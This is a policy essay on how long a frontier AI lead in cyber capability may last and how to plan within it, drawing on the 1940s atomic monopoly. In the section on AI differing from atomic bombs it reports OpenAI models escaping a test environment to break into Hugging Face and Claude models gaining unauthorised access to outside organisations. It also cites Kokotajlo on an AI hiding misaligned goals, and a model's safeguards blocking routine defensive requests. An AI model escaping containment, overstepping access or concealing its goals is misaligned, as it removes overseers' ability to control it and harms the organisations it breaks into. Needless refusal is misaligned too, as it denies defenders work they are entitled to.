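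Three weeks before its November report, the NCSC had said that experts were finding many more flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI mainly against old weaknesses that organisations had never fixed. Glasswing was designed to deal with unknown flaws, so it could have done little against such attacks. Routine measures, such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login, would have helped more.

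The timing does not show that Anthropic's restrictions, or its later release of Fable 5, caused the rise. The NCSC pointed to open models and stolen access in general, and did not trace the attacks to Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise, which began before Moonshot released the model.

### The price of patching quickly

After developers write a fix, users still have to install it, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Moonshot's test used recently published flaws, so it measured how well a model could attack users who had not yet updated. As models improve at this, organisations have less time to test a patch before installing it.

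The NCSC drew that conclusion on 1 December, after AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted flaw. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urges every organisation to reconsider its risks. The NCSC advised connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

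Installing patches that quickly can break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The evidence ties hurried patching only to the NSA's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

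For a hospital or a power company, an outage caused by a bad patch may do as much harm as a minor attack. Patching within hours makes most sense for systems that are exposed to the internet and can be restored easily. For other systems, it may be safer to disconnect them until someone has tested the fix.

### Who had to wait, and did the restriction help?

Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. By early June it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200. It chose well if the aim was to protect as many people as possible with few partners, since a fix by Microsoft or the Linux developers reaches a vast number of computers. But a small company or a school benefits only after it installs the update, and the update doesn't fix software written specially for that company or school.

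Defenders outside the United States had to wait longer. When the government began to relax its June order, it first approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, but not for partners abroad. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut Britain off in much the same way, though for far longer.

Fable 5 did not fully make up for the lack of access. CSO, a trade publication, reported that when Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, tried it on routine defensive work, it passed his requests to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards to block many harmless requests. It expanded its programme for approved security professionals on 6 October, only 17 days before Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro.

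The case for the restriction is that an open release in April would have given attackers the same model while Firefox still had those 271 flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) treats AI hacking ability as a national security risk that needs urgent action, and Epoch AI thought that wide access to such models would force everyone to patch much faster. But the release of GPT-5.5, which was not far behind, caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, although GPT-5.5 was the weaker model.

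On balance the restriction probably helped, mostly by giving large software companies a few months to repair their own products. It did much less for open-source software, which had too few people to check and fix flaws. At the summer's pace, a few more months would have left most of those flaws unfixed. Hiring reviewers and paying maintainers before the scan began would probably have helped more than a longer restriction. Unfixed flaws also do not stay secret indefinitely. Garrity found 18 that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws.

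### Restricted findings in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI now face a similar decision about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. In the summer, the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that an Anthropic team had used Claude to break cryptographic algorithms. By early December, the two companies had told the US government about further weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

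The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A weakness in a widely used algorithm can be much harder to repair than a flaw in one program. Banks, phone makers and governments may all have to replace the algorithm, and they have to agree on a new one so that their systems can still communicate. This could take longer than Glasswing's work, and nobody has announced a comparable group of partners to do it. If the weakness affects encryption, an attacker who copied messages years ago could read them even after the algorithm is replaced. The NSA has mixed interests, since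 it protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

Secrecy may not last long enough. Hiroshima showed other countries that an atomic bomb could be built, and followers now know that AI can find weaknesses of this kind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. With Mythos Preview, outsiders could test rival models to estimate how much time was left. But a government or criminal group that found the same weaknesses in an algorithm would have good reason to keep them secret, so the defenders might not learn that their time had run out.

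## Planning for a lead of unknown length

A leader can rarely know how long its lead will last, so it needs a plan that works for a range of end dates. American officials of the 1940s mostly relied on one date or did not plan at all. Anyone planning around a lead in frontier AI can learn from their mistakes, but the two kinds of lead differ in ways that affect the plan.

### How an AI lead differs from the atomic monopoly

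The American government owned the atomic bomb and the plants that made it, but private companies own the leading AI models. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. So a president who wants to hold back a model, or use it for defensive work, has to persuade or compel a company that needs to sell it.

Only one follower mattered in the 1940s, but an AI lead has several and ends when the first of them catches up, so it is shorter than it would be with one. Suppose five followers each have a 20 per cent chance of catching up within six months. If those chances are independent, the lead has a 33 per cent chance of lasting six months (0.8<sup>5</sup>), against 80 per cent with a single follower. Real followers use similar chips and read the same papers, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure would lie between the two.

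AI models are easier to copy than atomic bombs, which shortens the lead further. Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was of little use until the Soviet Union had plutonium, but a thief who steals a model's trained parameters needs only enough chips to run it. Even without theft, matching an old model gets cheaper over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* argues that nuclear controls were somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Chips are a similar bottleneck for building the best models, but they are much less of an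 obstacle to matching last year's models.

It is also unclear where an AI race would end. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the common belief that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage. The lack of a clear endpoint seriously weakens the comparison with the atomic monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The end of an AI lead can be dated only after someone chooses which ability to measure.

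Atomic bombs had almost no civilian use. AI is useful in nearly every industry, so a leader that withholds a model also holds back research, medicine and ordinary business. But hospitals and banks can use the leader's technology to defend themselves, which no city could do with atomic bombs in 1948.

AI systems may be dangerous to their owners. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The leader therefore faces a risk before any follower catches up, and might want to use its lead to reduce that risk.

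There is only one atomic monopoly to learn from. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a single large shock could have changed how it turned out, so they put less weight on the outcome than on how officials formed their beliefs and made decisions. The monopoly's four-year length is almost no evidence of how long an AI lead will last. But with any technology, planners can make the mistake of trusting a single most probable date for the end of a lead, or of not noticing that the estimate keeps changing.

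### What to do with an adaptation window

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation window an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a response to proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She accepts that the danger is real, but thinks such controls would eventually fail because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. She compares this to a hypothetical world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but in the end they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

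Toner sees two ways to lengthen the window. Developers can delay the spread of an ability, for instance by keeping new models private for some months. Researchers can recognise sooner that an ability is coming, for instance by testing how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Recognising an ability sooner has the advantage of not burdening ordinary users.

Bernardi and colleagues are more specific about how to use the time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. To adapt to the risk of an attack on a power grid, for example, governments can make attackers easier to catch and punish (avoidance), grid operators can find and patch weaknesses in their systems (defence), and hospitals can install backup power and cities can practise restarting the grid (remedies). Society should then measure what worked and look for the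 next risk.

Remedies are useful to a planner whose forecast is unreliable. A backup generator works whenever the attack comes, even if no one predicted how the attackers would get in, and it needs no AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) relies on AI to detect and contain attacks, but Toner thinks defenders should use a much wider range of measures.

The idea has critics, including some who broadly support it. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) warn that extra time is no use without a plan for using it. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus under control for about two years while people travelled freely inside the country. But China's vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones, and too few vulnerable old people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. Ee and Kraprayoon fear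 something similar for hospitals, water companies and ports, which lack the staff to build working defences even with access to a model. They want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that suit those organisations, and send engineers to install them.

Figures from Aspen Digital support this worry. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers are already known to be exploiting has risen from 32 days to 43, while the average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation has fallen below one day. A few more months of restricted access would not close the gap between the two. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safeguards on closed models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

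Toner admits that the window may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Somebody might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would close the window without warning. Most of these objections are reasons to start earlier and do more. Only a sudden jump in the hacking ability of existing models would defeat the approach, and measures already in place would still help.

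### A procedure

The record of the 1940s suggests a way of planning that does not depend on a good forecast.

1. Name the event that ends the lead. It should be something a tester can confirm, such as an open-weight model completing a particular simulated attack in half of its attempts. The right event depends on the preparation. The American detection network had to be ready for the first Soviet test, but civil defence only for the first usable bombs, more than two years later.
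2. Set an early date as well as a likely one. A reasonable early date is one by which the lead has about a 10 per cent chance of being over.
3. List the preparations and how long each will take, including the time needed to get money, staff and legal authority.
4. Subtract each duration from the early date. The result is the latest sensible start, and it comes soonest for the longest jobs.
5. Tie expensive later steps to signals, and choose the signals in advance, as the air force did when it set a radiation count that would trigger an alert.
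6. Review the forecast at regular intervals, comparing how far the end date has moved with how much time has passed.

In July 1948, such a review would have shown that the estimated time until a Soviet bomb had shrunk by only two months over the previous twenty. A forecast can change for good reasons, but the reviewer should ask why it changed.

AI offers some usable signals that a lead is shrinking. In July 2026, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at a simulated network attack. This was weak evidence of a reliable ability, but it came about three months before Moonshot began selling access to the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. A planner who had chosen "any success by an open-weight model" as a signal could have used those months to prepare.

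### The 1948 forecast as a plan

Suppose the lead lasts *L* months, and a preparation starts in month *s* and takes *p* months. The preparation is ready in time if *L* is greater than *s* + *p*, which has probability P(*L* > *s* + *p*).

We can apply this to the CIA's forecast of July 1948, counting that month as month 0. The CIA's earliest date for a first Soviet test was month 24, and its most probable date was month 60. The CIA attached no probabilities to these dates, so we assume that the chance of the first test falling in a given month rises steadily from zero in month 24 to a peak in month 60, then falls back to zero by month 96. Under this assumption, the lead has an even chance of lasting beyond month 60.

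A cautious planner would also allow for the chance that the analysts are wrong about the earliest date. Suppose that chance is one in five, and that if they are wrong, the test is equally likely to come at any time in the first 24 months. The table shows the results for a preparation that takes 18 months, roughly what the air force needed to get its detection network running.

| Plan | Work starts | Ready | Chance of being in time, trusting the CIA's earliest date | Chance with the one-in-five allowance | Actual delay after Joe-1 |
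|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for the most probable date | January 1952 | July 1953 | 50% | 40% | 46 months |
| Aim for the earliest date | January 1949 | July 1950 | 100% | 80% | 10 months |
| Start at once | July 1948 | January 1950 | 100% | 85% | 4 months |

All three plans would have been late, because the Soviet test came before any date the CIA thought possible. Aiming for the earliest date instead of the most probable one would have cut the delay by three years and required no better intelligence. Starting at once would have saved another six months.

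In the table, every late preparation counts as a failure, which is too harsh for many of them. A civil defence service that starts ten months late can still save people after that, but a detector that starts late may miss the event.

### A lead of 3 to 12 months

Suppose a company develops a dangerous AI ability, and the first follower is equally likely to match it at any time between 3 and 12 months later. The even spread is an assumption, but the range covers both the lags that Epoch AI and AISI measured for open-weight models in 2026 and Anthropic's forecast of when rivals would match Mythos Preview.

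Between months 3 and 12, the chance that the lead lasts beyond month *t* is (12 − *t*)/9. The middle of the range is month 7.5. The lead has an 11 per cent chance of ending by month 4, so month 4 is a reasonable early date. In the next table, the 43 days for fixing a flaw comes from real data, and the other durations are invented.

| Preparation | Time needed | Ready in time if begun when the ability appears | If begun three months later | If begun six months before | Latest start to finish by month 4 |
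|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a known flaw | 43 days | 100% | 84% | 100% | Month 2.6 |
| Hire and train reviewers | 4 months | 89% | 56% | 100% | Month 0 |
| Rebuild a hospital's network | 9 months | 33% | 0% | 100% | 5 months before |
| Replace a widely used encryption method | 18 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14 months before |

A planner who aimed to have the reviewers ready by month 7.5 would start hiring in month 3.5 and have a 50 per cent chance of being in time. Aiming for month 4 would raise the chance to 89 per cent but require starting immediately. In 1948, a planner working to the early date could wait six months before starting an 18-month job. With an AI lead this short, any job that takes more than four months has to start before the ability exists.

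This is why earlier recognition matters. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that some agreements and institutional reforms are possible only if people work on them before AI progress becomes extremely fast. People often won't know exactly which ability is coming, but they can still prepare. A hospital, for example, can separate its medical equipment from its office computers without knowing which model will attack it.

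Planners should also update their estimates as time passes. If no follower has caught up by month 6, the remaining range runs from month 6 to month 12, and its midpoint is three months away. A planner who still says "about seven months" is repeating the mistake of 1948. Reviewer training that began at month 6 would have a 33 per cent chance of finishing in time.

These percentages are only as reliable as the assumed range. If the forecast were wrong by the same proportion as the CIA's most probable date, a lead expected to last seven and a half months would last less than two months. Only the 43-day fix would then be ready, and 43 days is a median, so half of such fixes take longer.

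### The cost of being early

Starting early costs money that the planner could have spent elsewhere, and the threat may change before it arrives. A simple test is to multiply the increase in the chance of being ready by the harm that readiness would prevent, then compare the result with the extra cost.

For the reviewers in the example, starting at once instead of in month 3.5 raises the chance of being ready in time by 39 percentage points. If being ready would prevent $100 million of damage (another invented figure), the earlier start is worth up to $39 million. In the 1948 example, starting at once instead of in January 1949 raises the chance by only 5 points, so for the same damage the earlier start is worth at most $5 million.

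Writing a law or negotiating a contract can take a long time but is usually cheap, while equipment is often expensive and quicker to buy. Planners can therefore do the slow, cheap work first and wait for a signal before buying much equipment. They can also favour preparations that would be useful anyway. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, is investing more than $40 million in tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Much of that money would be well spent even if AI progress stopped, because hospitals suffered cyberattacks long before Mythos Preview.

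Ee and Kraprayoon note that restricting a model to buy time delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Unlike a generator, a restriction that proves unnecessary leaves nothing useful behind, so it needs stronger evidence of danger than most other preparations do.

### Spending the lead on making AI safer

Some people think the leader should use its lead mainly to make its own AI safe. A company that is six months ahead could, in principle, stop for almost six months to fix problems without falling behind.

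Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a limited promise to do this. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

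An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set safety requirements that did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to announce that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the announcement could trigger very burdensome measures.

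The new promise may create a similar incentive, since a company that must stop when it has clear evidence of a lead has a reason not to look hard for that evidence. The promise may also rarely apply, because the company with the top score on Epoch AI's index has changed within weeks, and companies do not reveal their best private models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is much weaker than a commitment.

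Even a clear lead may be too short to make superhuman AI safe. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that making such an AI reliably share human values will probably take more than a year. An AI that knew its goals differed from its developers' might hide this until they could no longer stop it, in which case ordinary testing would not reveal the failure. Developers might have to stop and restart training several times. Safety measures also take time and computing power.

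If Kokotajlo is right, the chance of finishing this work within a lead of 3 to 12 months is zero. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a plan for a company 1 to 12 months ahead, but acknowledges that the plan does not ensure a high degree of safety. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, allows 2 to 9 months if one company uses its own lead, 1 to 3 years if the US government secures the time, and 10 years with strong international cooperation. So anyone who expects the work to take several years needs an agreement with the followers as well as a lead.

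However, the leader might be able to pause for longer than its lead. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If the follower advances at half its normal speed while the leader stands still, a six-month lead allows a 12-month pause. Half speed is a made-up figure, and the true one could be much closer to full speed. Followers that learn mainly from released models would slow more if the leader paused before releasing its newest model than if it paused after.

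A lead of a few months could be valuable even if it didn't solve the whole problem. A developer could use the time to repeat its tests, correct a fault or improve its security, but would get more from it by doing the slower research beforehand. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a historical argument for this from the philosopher Toby Ord. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and Ord expects ideas about AI to leak as well. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving very little time for safety work that developers had put off.

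*Planning for extreme AI risks* similarly advises a developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation before AI greatly speeds up research. Its advice to increase model capabilities aggressively in the meantime is harder to defend. Doing so might secure a lead over rivals, but it would bring the dangerous period closer for everyone, including hospitals and governments that need years to prepare. Safety research can have a similar effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of technology races in which safety spending increases the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

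A company that pauses could help outside defenders as well as itself, but only if it tells them what its unreleased model can do. Otherwise they cannot begin the preparations that take longer than the lead.
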